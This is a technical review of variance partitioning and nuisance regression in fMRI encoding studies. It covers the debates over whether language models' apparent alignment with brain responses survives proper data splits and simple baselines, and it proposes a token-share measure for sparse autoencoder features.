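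Residualising removes only linear relationships. Vanhove plots two predictors with a correlation of zero even though one completely determines the other, and residualising would leave both unchanged.

Wurm and Fisicaro do accept that assigning the shared variance to an established predictor can be appropriate when a researcher wants to know only what a new predictor adds to it. The researcher can answer the same question with a hierarchical regression, which adds the new predictor in a second step and makes the order of priority obvious. Residualising each predictor against the other doesn't avoid the choice. In the reading data, the two residualised predictors had a correlation of −0.70, so they were as collinear as before.

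### Removing the nuisance from predictors, responses or both

Researchers can residualise the predictors, the brain responses or both, and the choice affects the result. The previous section's example voxel had scores of 0.30 for the low-level property, 0.40 for the semantic one and 0.45 for both together. These scores are consistent with a correlation of either 0.58 or 0.96 between the two properties. The table shows the variance explained in each case, as a share of the original response's variance, when a researcher removes the low-level property and then uses the semantic one to predict the response.

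| Low-level property removed from | Weight, correlation 0.58 | Variance, correlation 0.58 | Weight, correlation 0.96 | Variance, correlation 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic property | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| Response | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.42 | 0.15 |

Removing the nuisance from the semantic property, or from both the property and the response, recovers the correct unique part, 0.15. Removing it only from the response underestimates the unique part, and the estimate is close to zero when the correlation is high. This happens because the property still contains the overlap but the response doesn't. Any weight on the property therefore adds the overlap to the prediction as error, so the fitted weight is smaller.

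The denominator can also cause confusion. Once the nuisance is removed from the response, regression software reports the variance explained as a share of the remaining variance, 0.70 here. Removing the nuisance from both the predictors and the response would therefore give a reported $R^2$ of 0.15/0.70, or 0.21.

In *Multi-Modal Brain Encoding Models for Multi-Modal Stimuli*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) used activations from AI models that process both video and sound to predict the brain responses of six people watching films. To remove video information from the activations, they trained a linear map from a video-only model's activations to the combined ones and subtracted its prediction. They left the brain responses unchanged and tested how well the remaining activations predicted them. They attribute part of the original accuracy to video for one type of model, and to both video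 and sound for another. The drop in accuracy reflects variance shared with the removed features, so it would include any contribution from sound that the video features can predict, such as speech that accompanies moving lips.

Gong, Huth and colleagues (*Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex*, 2023) removed information only from the responses. They were looking for brain areas that respond to which speech sounds are present, rather than to whether someone is speaking. They first predicted each voxel's response from 448 sound frequencies and the number of speech sounds, then subtracted the prediction and fitted their other models to what remained. This addresses a weakness in LeBel and colleagues' study, where every feature space could distinguish speech from silence.

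Removing nuisances from the response alone may also have led Gong and colleagues to underestimate how much variance the identity of speech sounds explains. In an unpenalised regression, this removal does no harm if the remaining predictors can reproduce the nuisance exactly, because the regression can then cancel the overlap. The predictors can roughly reproduce the number of speech sounds, which is the sum of the features for individual sounds, but they probably can't reproduce the 448 frequencies.

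When brain-imaging researchers combine data from several sites, they also subtract differences between scanners. *Site effects how-to and when* warns that this can remove too much or too little if the sites differ in other ways, such as the kinds of people scanned. It also cites work in which the procedure gave overconfident results when groups were unevenly spread across sites.

A partial correlation removes the nuisance from both variables being correlated. In Westfall and Yarkoni's example, the residuals of ice cream sales and pool deaths still correlate at 0.33 after each is regressed on the heat ratings, which shows that removing a nuisance from both variables doesn't compensate for measuring it badly.

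### Penalties and small samples

All these equivalences assume regressions without a penalty, but most encoding models use ridge regression, whose penalty can change the partition. Suppose both properties in the voxel example have a variance of 1, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights is added to the average squared error. If the correlation between the properties is 0.58, the unique parts stay at about 0.05 for the low-level property and 0.15 for the semantic one. If the correlation is 0.96, the low-level unique part falls from 0.05 to 0.002, the semantic unique part falls from 0.15 to 0.10, and the shared part rises from 0.25 to 0.30. In the second case, the low-level property was useful only through a large negative weight, which the penalty shrinks.

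Vanhove's simulations show a related bias. When the two predictors were strongly correlated, ridge regression overestimated the weaker one's weight and underestimated the stronger one's. These weights are therefore a poor basis for deciding which predictor matters more, even if the model makes better predictions.

Lescroart and colleagues avoided regularization penalties because these complicate variance partitioning. They could do so because they had 1,260 training photographs and only 33 predictors. De Heer and colleagues had more semantic weights than time points, so they could not avoid penalties.

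Combining residualising with ridge regression introduces another bias. Fitting a ridge model to residualised semantic properties gives the same semantic weights as fitting a joint model that penalises the semantic properties but not the low-level ones. The combination therefore assigns all the shared variance to the low-level properties and also leaves them unpenalised.

Small samples inflate $R^2$ on the data used for fitting, because even useless predictors raise it there. In Wurm and Fisicaro's simulation with 100 observations and two uncorrelated predictors, the average $R^2$ was 0.165, although the true value was 0.151. On new data, useless predictors lower $R^2$. Without a penalty, each one reduces it by roughly $1/N$ of the unexplained variance, where $N$ is the number of training observations. A large feature space can therefore appear to have less unique variance than it does, or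 even a negative amount.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared activations from Meta's LLaMA3-70B with other descriptions of the same concepts, including one with 66 numbers per concept that came from human similarity judgments. To guard against differences in size, they first compressed the activations to the same number of dimensions as each alternative. They describe the resulting unique variance for the language model as conservative, since compression can discard useful information. A partition based on orthogonalisation, which makes the feature spaces uncorrelated, gave qualitatively similar results.

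### Correcting impossible results

Gong and colleagues tried to prevent inconsistent partitions by choosing the penalties for the joint model and reusing them in the smaller models. This stops differences in the penalties from adding to the differences between scores, though the smaller models might have predicted better with their own penalties. They then corrected the $R^2$ values for biases that could lead to what they call "nonsensical results".

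With unlimited data and no penalty, adding a feature space can never make the best prediction worse. A negative unique part must therefore come from noise, the penalty or some other flaw in the estimation, so it is reasonable to correct it. But a negative shared part can be real, as the example with the two microphones shows.

De Heer and colleagues' correction, which removes every negative part, doesn't make this distinction. In the microphone example, it would change the score for the first recording from 0.5 to 0.67, for the second from 0 to 0.17, and for both together from 1 to 0.83. The shared part would then be zero, but the recording of the hum would appear to explain 17% of the response on its own, when it actually explains none. Researchers who use such a correction should therefore publish the original scores too, so readers can check whether the correction has hidden suppression.

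## What have the disputes over nuisance regression in fMRI settled?

A nuisance regressor is a predictor that researchers include only to discount its influence, such as head movement or the number of words per second. Researchers now largely agree that, to check whether a nuisance explains a result, they should report how well it predicts brain activity by itself and test models on stretches of data separate from the training data. They still disagree about which variables are nuisances. Many candidates are correlated with the brain's response to language, so discounting them can also remove part of what a study is looking for.

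### Subtracting the whole-brain average

The older dispute comes from studies that scan people at rest to measure which brain areas have activity that rises and falls together. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect the signal across the whole brain, so without correction most areas appear positively correlated. Global signal regression averages the signal of all voxels at each moment, uses that average to predict each voxel's signal, and keeps only the residuals.

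In 2005, an influential study reported two large brain networks with opposite activity, but it did not address how global signal regression affected them. Murphy and colleagues showed in 2009 that the procedure makes some negative correlations unavoidable. Let $y_v$ be the activity of voxel $v$ over time, with its mean removed, and let $g$ be the average over all voxels. The residual is

$$r_v = y_v - b_v\,g, \qquad b_v = \frac{y_v \cdot g}{g \cdot g}.$$

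The slopes $b_v$ average to 1, because the $y_v$ average to $g$. The residuals of all voxels therefore sum to zero at every moment, and for any chosen voxel $s$,

$$\sum_v r_v \cdot r_s = 0.$$

The voxel's product with itself is positive, so its products with the other voxels must sum to a negative number. If a brain consisted of three unrelated networks of equal size and variance, the procedure would give each pair of networks a correlation of −0.5.

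Subtracting the token part of an activation has a similar effect, because each token's context parts average to zero. In the example from the first section, the activations for the two uses of "bank" were (5, 3) and (5, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Their context parts, (0, 2) and (0, −2), point in opposite directions.

Fox and colleagues confirmed the mathematics in the same year, but found that it could not explain several properties of the opposed networks and that the procedure made correlations match brain anatomy better. They therefore thought the procedure could be beneficial, while Murphy and colleagues advised against it.

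The whole-brain average also contains neural activity. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (Murphy and Fox, 2017) cites recordings in monkeys where electrical activity at a single site correlated with the fMRI signal across nearly the entire cortex. Removing the average can also distort comparisons between people. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (*The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, 2013) found that removing it from data on people with and without autism changed the rank order of correlations between brain regions and reversed the direction of group differences.

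Murphy and Fox, who had led the two opposing papers of 2009, agreed that the procedure is neither right nor wrong in itself. They compared it to studying ripples on a windy pond, where finding the wind's direction requires the movement common to the whole surface, but finding where a pebble fell may require removing that movement. They also noted that a result which appears only after the correction isn't necessarily an artefact, since noise may have hidden it before. They settled the mathematics and how to report the method, but concluded that whether to use it depends on the research question.

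### Shuffled data and brain scores

The newer dispute is about using language models to predict brain activity. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets. The best model, GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, and even untrained models did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the models' architecture may itself make them more brain-like.

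In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data, focusing mainly on the first of these datasets. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) then extended the work to all three datasets and 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*.

| Dataset | People | Material | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
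| Pereira | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages, read | fMRI, one value per sentence |
| Fedorenko | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read word by word | 97 electrodes in or on the brain, one value per word |
| Blank | 5 | eight stories, heard | fMRI in 60 regions, one value every two seconds |

Schrimpf and colleagues had split the data at random, so one sentence of a passage could be in the training set and the next in the test set. Brain activity measured a few seconds apart tends to be similar whatever the person is reading. A regression can therefore predict the response to a test sentence from the responses to its neighbours, without using any information about language.

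To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline from sentence order alone. It has one column per sentence, with a 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others. They blurred the columns within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences get similar numbers and sentences from different passages share no nonzero columns. If the test set consists of whole passages, this baseline can't predict anything.

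With random splits, the baseline predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL the baseline could account for:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

The result was over 80% for Pereira, over 50% for Fedorenko and nearly 100% for Blank. In the 2024 analysis, which treated the two Pereira experiments separately, the figures were 81.5% and 62.7%.

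Shimizu and colleagues used this ratio for speech models. It gives the baseline all the shared variance, so it shows only what the baseline could explain. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variance their baseline predicts probably comes from language, because sentences in one passage are about the same topic. But a language model's score on random splits is still not evidence about language if a baseline that contains no words can match it.

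The choice of split also changed which layers best predicted the brain responses. With random splits on the Pereira data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL did best, but when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the middle layers did. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between scores from the two kinds of split was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how they combined the activations of a sentence's tokens.

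GPT2-XL still predicted brain responses when whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, though less well. But the main findings from comparing models did not survive this change. Models that process text only from left to right, like GPT-2, did not consistently outperform other language models. The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction was not significant among language models that use context. It appeared only when the comparison included static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context.

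### Position and word rate

A second problem remains even with correct splits, because brain activity may follow simple properties of the stimulus. Hadidi and colleagues built another baseline from position and word rate. For the Pereira dataset, it contains a sentence's place in the passage and its number of words. They also added GloVe, a set of static word vectors, because this improved the baseline for that dataset. For Fedorenko, the baseline contains only the word's place in the sentence. For Blank, it contains the time since the story began and the number of words in each two-second interval.

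| Dataset | Baseline | Share of GPT2-XL's variance it could explain | Where GPT2-XL significantly improved on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | position, number of words, GloVe | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko | position | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank | position, word rate | nearly 100% | no region |

Three other language models gave similar results. The figure for Pereira cannot be attributed to position and sentence length alone, because GloVe also carries information about word meaning.

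Position and sentence length could nevertheless explain about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained in the Pereira dataset, and over 80% of the variance that a set of syntactic features explained. Hadidi and colleagues report that the syntactic features improved significantly on position and sentence length in 0.00066% of voxels. That would be less than one of the 13,553 voxels, so the true figure is probably 0.066%, or nine voxels. Either way, this dataset is poorly suited to finding out which properties of language a model shares with the brain.

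The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT2-XL. Each of its layers has 1,600 numbers per token, while the larger Pereira experiment has only 384 sentences, so the regression can easily fit noise. Hadidi and colleagues used banded ridge regression to reduce this problem, but they accept that large models may still be at a disadvantage. In Blank, GPT2-XL explained almost no variance, so any percentage of that variance is unstable. With five participants, their test of whether a model beats a baseline can reach significance only if the model does better in all five.

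Large numbers of dimensions could also create spurious similarity between models and brains. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between model activations and fMRI responses persisted after dimensionality reduction. This resolves that concern but leaves open whether position and word rate explain the correlations.

It is also unclear whether position is a nuisance. In the original study of the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rose from word to word through a sentence, and the researchers interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A predictor for word position fits that rise very well. Hadidi and colleagues accept that in the Pereira and Fedorenko datasets, position may stand for linguistic content, for position itself or for both. In the Blank dataset, the signal appears at the start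 of each story, which looks more like an artefact. Antonello and colleagues had earlier found such a signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and removed that part from their test data.

### What untrained models predict

The evidence is clearer for untrained models. In each dataset Hadidi and colleagues tested, position and word rate could explain over 98% of the variance explained by GPT2-XL with random weights. The untrained model did not add significantly to what those two features explained in any voxel, electrode or region.

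Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained network can still carry this information. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to its input. Even when these vectors are random, they are the same for every text, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar activations. The information about sentence length comes from the network's nonlinear step, which turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. The researchers represented each sentence by summing its tokens' activations, so the sum grew with every token.

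They also tested individual voxels in the Pereira data. Before correction for multiple tests, untrained GPT2-XL significantly improved on sentence length and position in 1.83% of voxels in one experiment and 1.33% in the other. That is less than the 5% expected by chance.

This is close to the results of Heap and colleagues, whose dictionaries for random networks scored well on interpretability mainly because of single-token features. In both cases a random network scored high without any learning. Feghhi and colleagues also named two simple properties and showed that nothing significant was left once they had included them. The equivalent for dictionaries would be to show that token identity fully accounts for the scores of a random network's features.

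### Nastase's objections

Nastase (2025), responding to a preprint of this work in *Open reviews*, agrees that researchers should basically never use random splits for data of this kind and calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain errors. Nastase mainly worries that readers will take a problem with one group of studies as a problem with all research that compares language models with brains.

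Nastase checked a selection of other papers and found that they had split their data properly. Other studies also support the link between predicting the next word and predicting brain activity, including one that recorded about 100 people with each of two methods and another in which each person heard five hours of stories. The three datasets used by Schrimpf and colleagues are small by comparison, and two of them consist of isolated sentences or short passages. With such material, the brain may react more strongly to a sentence appearing on the screen than to the sentence's content.

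The choice of voxels may matter too. Schrimpf and colleagues, and their later critics, used only areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. An area can meet this condition by responding strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. Nastase therefore raises the possibility that the selection favours areas where position and word rate predict activity unusually well. Hadidi and colleagues reply that activity in these areas does vary reliably from sentence to sentence, but they list the restriction to these areas as a limitation.

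Nastase also points out that many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016, when Huth and colleagues included word rate, the rate of speech sounds and the speech sounds themselves alongside their semantic features. Later studies put such variables in a separate group with its own penalty. So the two sides agree that word rate belongs in the model, and that leaving it out was a weakness of the work on these three datasets.

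The review also recommends stricter tests, such as training and testing on texts that share no words. This would help separate tokens from meaning, because a regression that had only memorised a response for each word would fail on new words, while one that had learned something about their meanings could still succeed.

The published paper is more careful than the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which concludes that interesting connections between models and brains on these datasets are "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published abstract attributes only "some apparent alignment" to such causes and adds that many studies avoid them. The last claim rests on a wider survey, in which only one of 28 studies on other datasets had used random splits. Hadidi and colleagues also state that their results do not cover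 larger collections of natural stories.

### Controlling by changing the text

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, controlled for simple explanations by changing the model and its input instead of adding regressors. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one word every half second. The models were three small versions of GPT-2, which received 20 words at a time.

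First, they scrambled the order of the 20 words. The model still received the same words at the same rate, so any loss in brain prediction should come from information that depends on word order. But scrambling also makes the next word harder to predict. To separate the two effects, Merlin and Toneva trained a second version of each model on other parts of the chapter. They stopped the training at a point where scrambling harmed next-word prediction about equally in the two versions. Then they compared the losses in brain prediction:

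$$(\text{tuned} - \text{tuned, scrambled}) - (\text{original} - \text{original, scrambled}).$$

This difference was positive in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, for all three models. It should have been about zero if next-word prediction explained everything. Merlin and Toneva suspect that the tuned models had become better at representing combinations of words.

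The result is suggestive but fairly weak. Merlin and Toneva note that statistical significance was hard to achieve with eight readers who varied a lot, and the effect shrank as the models got larger. The subtraction also assumes that brain prediction rises linearly with next-word prediction. They support this with a correlation of 0.61 in their own data and with the findings of Schrimpf and colleagues, but Hadidi and colleagues could not reproduce those findings with proper splits. If the relationship is curved, equal losses in next-word prediction could produce unequal losses in brain prediction, and part of the remaining difference would not come from combinations of words.

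*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) reports that next-word prediction depends especially on the earliest and most recent words in the context. Brain prediction relies more strongly on recent words, but over a wider span. This also suggests that the two depend on somewhat different information, though the reliance on recent words could still have a shallow explanation.

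### Dictionary features as predictors of brain activity

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used dictionary features themselves to predict voxel responses. Eight people heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers took SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens in a sentence. For each voxel, they selected a small set of features and always added the sentence's average surprisal, a common measure of how hard it is to process. A token's surprisal is the negative log of the probability that a model gives it.

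The best SAE in the study was a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to arrange features in nested groups from general to specific. Its features predicted voxels about as well as the full activations did, using an average of 18 features per voxel. Adding the features to surprisal improved prediction a lot in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete content, but not significantly in voxels that earlier work had linked to processing difficulty. Activity in frontal language areas tracked surprisal relatively closely, while the features improved prediction more in temporal areas, and two other datasets showed the same pattern. Because the comparison measures what the features add to surprisal, it attributes all the variance the two share to surprisal.

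Two of the features that Lepori and colleagues selected most often, numbers 44 and 71, have no obvious meaning and fire on the first token of a sentence. If such a feature has a strength of 12 there and 0 everywhere else, its average is 1.2 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.8 in one of 15. Averaging therefore turns the feature into a measure of token count. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a higher count means the tokenizer split more words into pieces, which happens mostly to rare words. Lepori and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that the features capture some aspect of form or difficulty that average surprisal misses.

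The two most frequently selected features in the language areas were feature 44 and feature 79, the latter labeled as descriptions of places and scenes. So a feature can predict brain activity well without being semantic. Adding the token count as a separate predictor would show whether features 44 and 71 contribute anything beyond it.

There is better evidence that other features in the study represent content. Lepori and colleagues found a group of voxels that tracked features for people, emotions and pronouns, then searched the rest of the left hemisphere for voxels with the same profile. In the five participants with more than three such voxels, 80% of them were in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of voxels that the features predicted well but with a different profile. The search did not use location, so this result makes a simple artefact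 less likely, although three of the eight participants showed no clear pattern.

### The strictest controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a much more demanding test called L-PACT. It uses electrode recordings of people watching films (Brain Treebank) or listening to a podcast (Podcast ECoG), and magnetic recordings of people listening to stories (MEG-MASC). A language model has to pass four tests:

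- It must predict brain activity better than a nuisance baseline and the best of several altered or random versions of its features.
- Its pattern of results across brain sites must resemble the brain's own pattern.
- Removing a particular kind of information, such as surprisal, must harm the matching predictions most.
- The match must be reasonably large compared with how well brain recordings match one another.

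None of the 146 combinations of model, layer and dataset in the final analysis passed, and Jia classifies all of them as explained by the controls. Most of the positive controls, which check that the method can detect something real, passed. Repeated recordings from Brain Treebank matched each other, and an artificial signal that Jia inserted passed all four tests. A similar comparison between listeners in Podcast ECoG failed.

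This is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive correlation between predicted and actual responses before any control, so in most cases there was little prediction for the controls to explain. The models were also small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 final results came from MEG-MASC.

Comparing a model with the best of several controls makes the test even harder to pass, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high by luck. With eight equally good controls and independent noise, the best one would on average score 1.4 standard deviations above their true level. A model that was truly better by one standard deviation would usually lose. Some of the controls also contain a good deal of linguistic information. One presents each sentence without the preceding ones, so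 a model can beat it only by using information from earlier sentences. Jia acknowledges that such controls can absorb genuine responses to language.

A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), used the same three sources but far more comparisons from the two sets of electrode recordings. Of 432 combinations, 67 passed the test of prediction against controls, 38 in Brain Treebank and 29 in Podcast ECoG. Eighteen of the 67 used the model's embedding layer, which represents tokens before the model has added any context, so they give no evidence that context matters.

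Averages over participants were still below the best controls in all three datasets, and the average correlations were at most 0.006. The follow-up also reports how strong an artificial signal must be for the whole procedure to detect it 80% of the time, but on a scale that can't be compared with real brain responses. The positive controls therefore show that the procedure works for strong signals, but not that it would detect a weak response to language.

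### Which variables are nuisances?

All these researchers would probably agree that a score should be compared with a baseline, and that test data must not be adjacent in time to training data. They disagree about what belongs in the baseline, and several variables that are controlled for in one study are what researchers are looking for in another.

| Variable | Discounted by | Treated as a finding by |
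|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | Hadidi and colleagues | the original study of the Fedorenko data |
| How predictable the words are | Merlin and Toneva | Lepori and colleagues |
| Meanings of single words | Merlin and Toneva | de Heer and colleagues |
| Context within a sentence | Jia | LeBel and colleagues |

Statistics can't resolve these differences, because a regression treats nuisance variables and variables of interest the same way, but outside knowledge sometimes can. Head movement and breathing have causes that researchers can measure separately, and few people would consider either to be part of understanding language. Word position and predictability can't be classed as nuisances on the same grounds, because a listener's brain may well use both.

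Token identity is more like word position than head movement, because it is the model's input rather than a measurement error, and later layers may use it. Murphy and Fox advise choosing the correction that best suits the question. Following that advice, researchers could remove the token part when looking for effects of context and keep it when they want to know what the model represents.

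## How would variance partitioning work on a dictionary feature?

Variance partitioning would give each dictionary feature a token share, the fraction of its variance that the identity of the current token explains. Researchers could extend the calculation to longer contexts, with less ambiguity than in most fMRI work. The token share measures how well the token predicts the feature, not whether the feature has a meaning, so a semantic feature can score higher than one tied to a single word. No published study seems to have measured token shares across a whole dictionary. Their properties can be derived from the definition, but the closest tests involve single neurons, whole activations and classifiers trained on activations.

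### The token share

Let $f$ be a feature's strength at a token position and $t$ the current token. Then

$$\text{token share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The numerator is the variance across tokens of the feature's average strength on each token, weighted by token frequency. By the law of total variance, the share lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a text contains only two tokens, "bank" and "tree", equally often. A feature fires with strength 1 on half the uses of "bank" and never on "tree". Its average strength is 0.5 on "bank", 0 on "tree" and 0.25 overall. Both token averages differ from the overall average by 0.25, so their variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The feature equals 1 at a quarter of positions and 0 elsewhere, so its total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Token identity therefore explains 0.0625/0.1875, or one third, of the feature's variance,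 even though the feature fires on only one token.

This feature's token concentration would be 1, because concentration measures how well firing predicts the token, and this feature fires only on "bank". The token share measures how well the token predicts firing, and knowing that the token is "bank" isn't enough to tell whether this feature fires.

More generally, if a token makes up a proportion $p$ of the text and the feature fires with strength 1 on a fraction $q$ of its uses and nowhere else, the token share is

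$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}.$$

Most tokens are rare, so $p$ is close to 0 and the share is close to $q$. For a feature that fires on several rare tokens, the share is roughly the average of $q$ over the positions where it fires. The table applies this approximation to the three imaginary "bank" features from earlier and to a topic feature. It assumes that three quarters of the uses of "bank" are financial, that "lender" is always financial, and that "bank" is three times as common as "lender".

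| Feature | Token share |
|---|---|
| fires on every "bank" | about 1 |
| fires on "bank" only in financial text | about 0.75 |
| fires on "lender" and the financial "bank" | about 0.83 |
| fires equally often on every token, depending on topic | 0 |

The semantic feature has a higher token share than the one tied to the financial "bank", because "lender" predicts it perfectly. Like the split of an activation, the shares depend on the corpus. If only a quarter of the uses of "bank" were financial, the "bank" feature's share would fall to 0.25.

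A real topic feature would rarely have a token share of 0, since topics have their own vocabulary. Suppose a feature fires throughout financial texts, which make up 5% of a corpus, and a tenth of the tokens in those texts appear nowhere else. If the remaining vocabulary is spread evenly across the corpus, the token share is about 0.10. A share of 0 also doesn't show that a feature tracks meaning, because a feature that fired at every tenth position, whatever the token, would score 0 too.

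To find the token share, researchers have to average the feature's strengths instead of running the encoder on the token part of the activation, which is an average of activations. Suppose a feature's input before ReLU is 1 for one sense of "bank" and −1.2 for the other, and both senses are equally common. The feature's average strength is 0.5, but its average input is −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0.

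### Adding context one token at a time

A feature with a low token share may still depend on something shallow, such as the previous word. To check, researchers can calculate the share for the last two tokens, then the last three, and so on. Let $t_1$ be the current token, $t_2$ the one before it, and

$$S_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid t_1, \dots, t_k]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

These predictors are nested, because the last two tokens include the last one. Adding a token splits each group of positions into smaller groups, which can only move variance from within groups to between them. So $S_1 \le S_2 \le S_3 \le \dots$, and no gain $S_k - S_{k-1}$ can be negative. The share reaches 1 when the predictor is the whole preceding text.

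We can show this with the "bank" and "tree" example if we look only at positions where the current word is one of these two and vary the word before it.

| Last two tokens | Proportion of positions | How often the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| "central bank" | 1/8 | always |
| "river bank" | 1/8 | never |
| "the bank" | 1/4 | half the time |
| "the tree" | 1/2 | never |

The feature still fires on half the uses of "bank", so $S_1$ is one third. The variance of the four averages is 0.125, which makes $S_2$ two thirds. The current token explains a third of the variance, the previous word adds another third, and the final third depends on earlier text. If this feature tracks the financial sense, the previous word identifies the sense of "bank" in only half of its uses.

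Because the contexts are nested, a researcher also has to enter them from shortest to longest to give every step a chance to contribute. If the pair came first, the current token could add nothing, since the pair already contains it.

### Predictors that do not nest

When neither predictor contains the other, the gains depend on which one the researcher enters first. In the same example, the current token explains 3/9 of the variance if it is entered first, but adds only 2/9 if it is entered after the previous word, which explains 4/9 on its own. The difference of 1/9 is variance that either predictor could explain.

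Token and topic don't nest either, and their shared part can be negative even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose "bank" and "tree" are equally common, half the uses of each come from financial texts, and the feature fires only on "bank" in those texts. Token alone explains a third of the variance, topic alone explains a third, and the two together explain all of it. The usual formula gives a shared part of 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = −1/3. It is negative because of an interaction between token and topic, since the feature fires only when both conditions hold. A regression that adds a token effect to a topic effect would explain only two thirds of the variance and give a shared part of zero.

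Interactions may be common in dictionaries, because an encoder's threshold can make a feature fire only when several conditions are met at once. A partition of a feature's variance should therefore list the interaction separately instead of letting it appear as negative overlap.

The nested calculation avoids negative parts, but it assigns to the token all the variance that token and topic share. It measures how much context explains beyond the token, which is a narrower question than how much of the feature is about the token.

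### Measurements on neurons and whole activations

The closest tested relative of the token share comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for universal neurons, meaning ones that activate on the same inputs in every model. Between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified. To find out what these neurons responded to, they ran several hundred automated tests, each with a yes-or-no label $y$ such as "the token contains a digit". The score is the reduction in the neuron's variance once the label is known:

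$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

where $v$ is the neuron's activation and $\beta$ the proportion of positions with a positive label. When the label depends only on the current token, this is the token share with the whole vocabulary merged into two groups. Since two groups are coarser than the full vocabulary, the score can't exceed the neuron's token share.

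The most common type of universal neuron activated on a particular word or part of a word, and most of these neurons were in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues then shifted the labels by one position and found many neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6. If the calculation had used only the current token, these neurons could have seemed to depend on rich context.

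In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) came closer to the nested calculation. For each neuron in a six-layer model, they took strongly activating passages and added context to the left of the key token until the neuron reached half its original activation. They built a graph of the necessary tokens from ten passages per neuron and tested it on ten others. The graph predicted the neuron's firing better than two simple baselines, one of which looked up the current token in a table. But every test passage contained strong activity, so the result is only weak evidence about the neuron's variance in ordinary text.

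*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of whole activations between words, grammatical classes and their interaction. To keep word and class from overlapping, it uses only words that occur in both of two classes, such as "walk" as a noun and a verb, and gives the classes equal weight when averaging. Across six models and two grammatical distinctions, word identity explained 19–38% of the variance, class 1–3% and the interaction 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% depended on the particular context. These figures may not hold for ordinary text, because the sample excludes words that belong to only one class.

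Abrahao grouped positions by the next token and added a coarser level by sorting the tokens into ten clusters. In all but one unusual model, the clusters explained 4–12% of the variance, and token identity within clusters explained another 4–13%.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that individual tokens account for about 1–10% of the variance in the layers at which a feature is active. This figure is not a token share, although it sounds similar.

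### Which fMRI lessons apply

The largest difference from fMRI is that a model given the same text produces essentially the same activation every time, so researchers don't need a noise ceiling. They can also collect far more data than in an fMRI study. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, used 100 million tokens.

The token step also avoids the problem of an imperfectly measured nuisance variable, because the token is known exactly. Averaging a feature's strength on each token captures any dependence on the token, linear or not.

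Rare tokens still cause overfitting. If a feature has no relation to the token, the share calculated from $N$ positions with $K$ different tokens averages $(K-1)/(N-1)$ instead of zero. For 50,000 tokens and a million positions, that is 5%. With 100 million positions it falls to 0.05%, but it rises again for longer sequences. If those positions contained 10 million different token pairs, it would average 10%. Once every sequence is unique, the calculated share is 100% for any feature.

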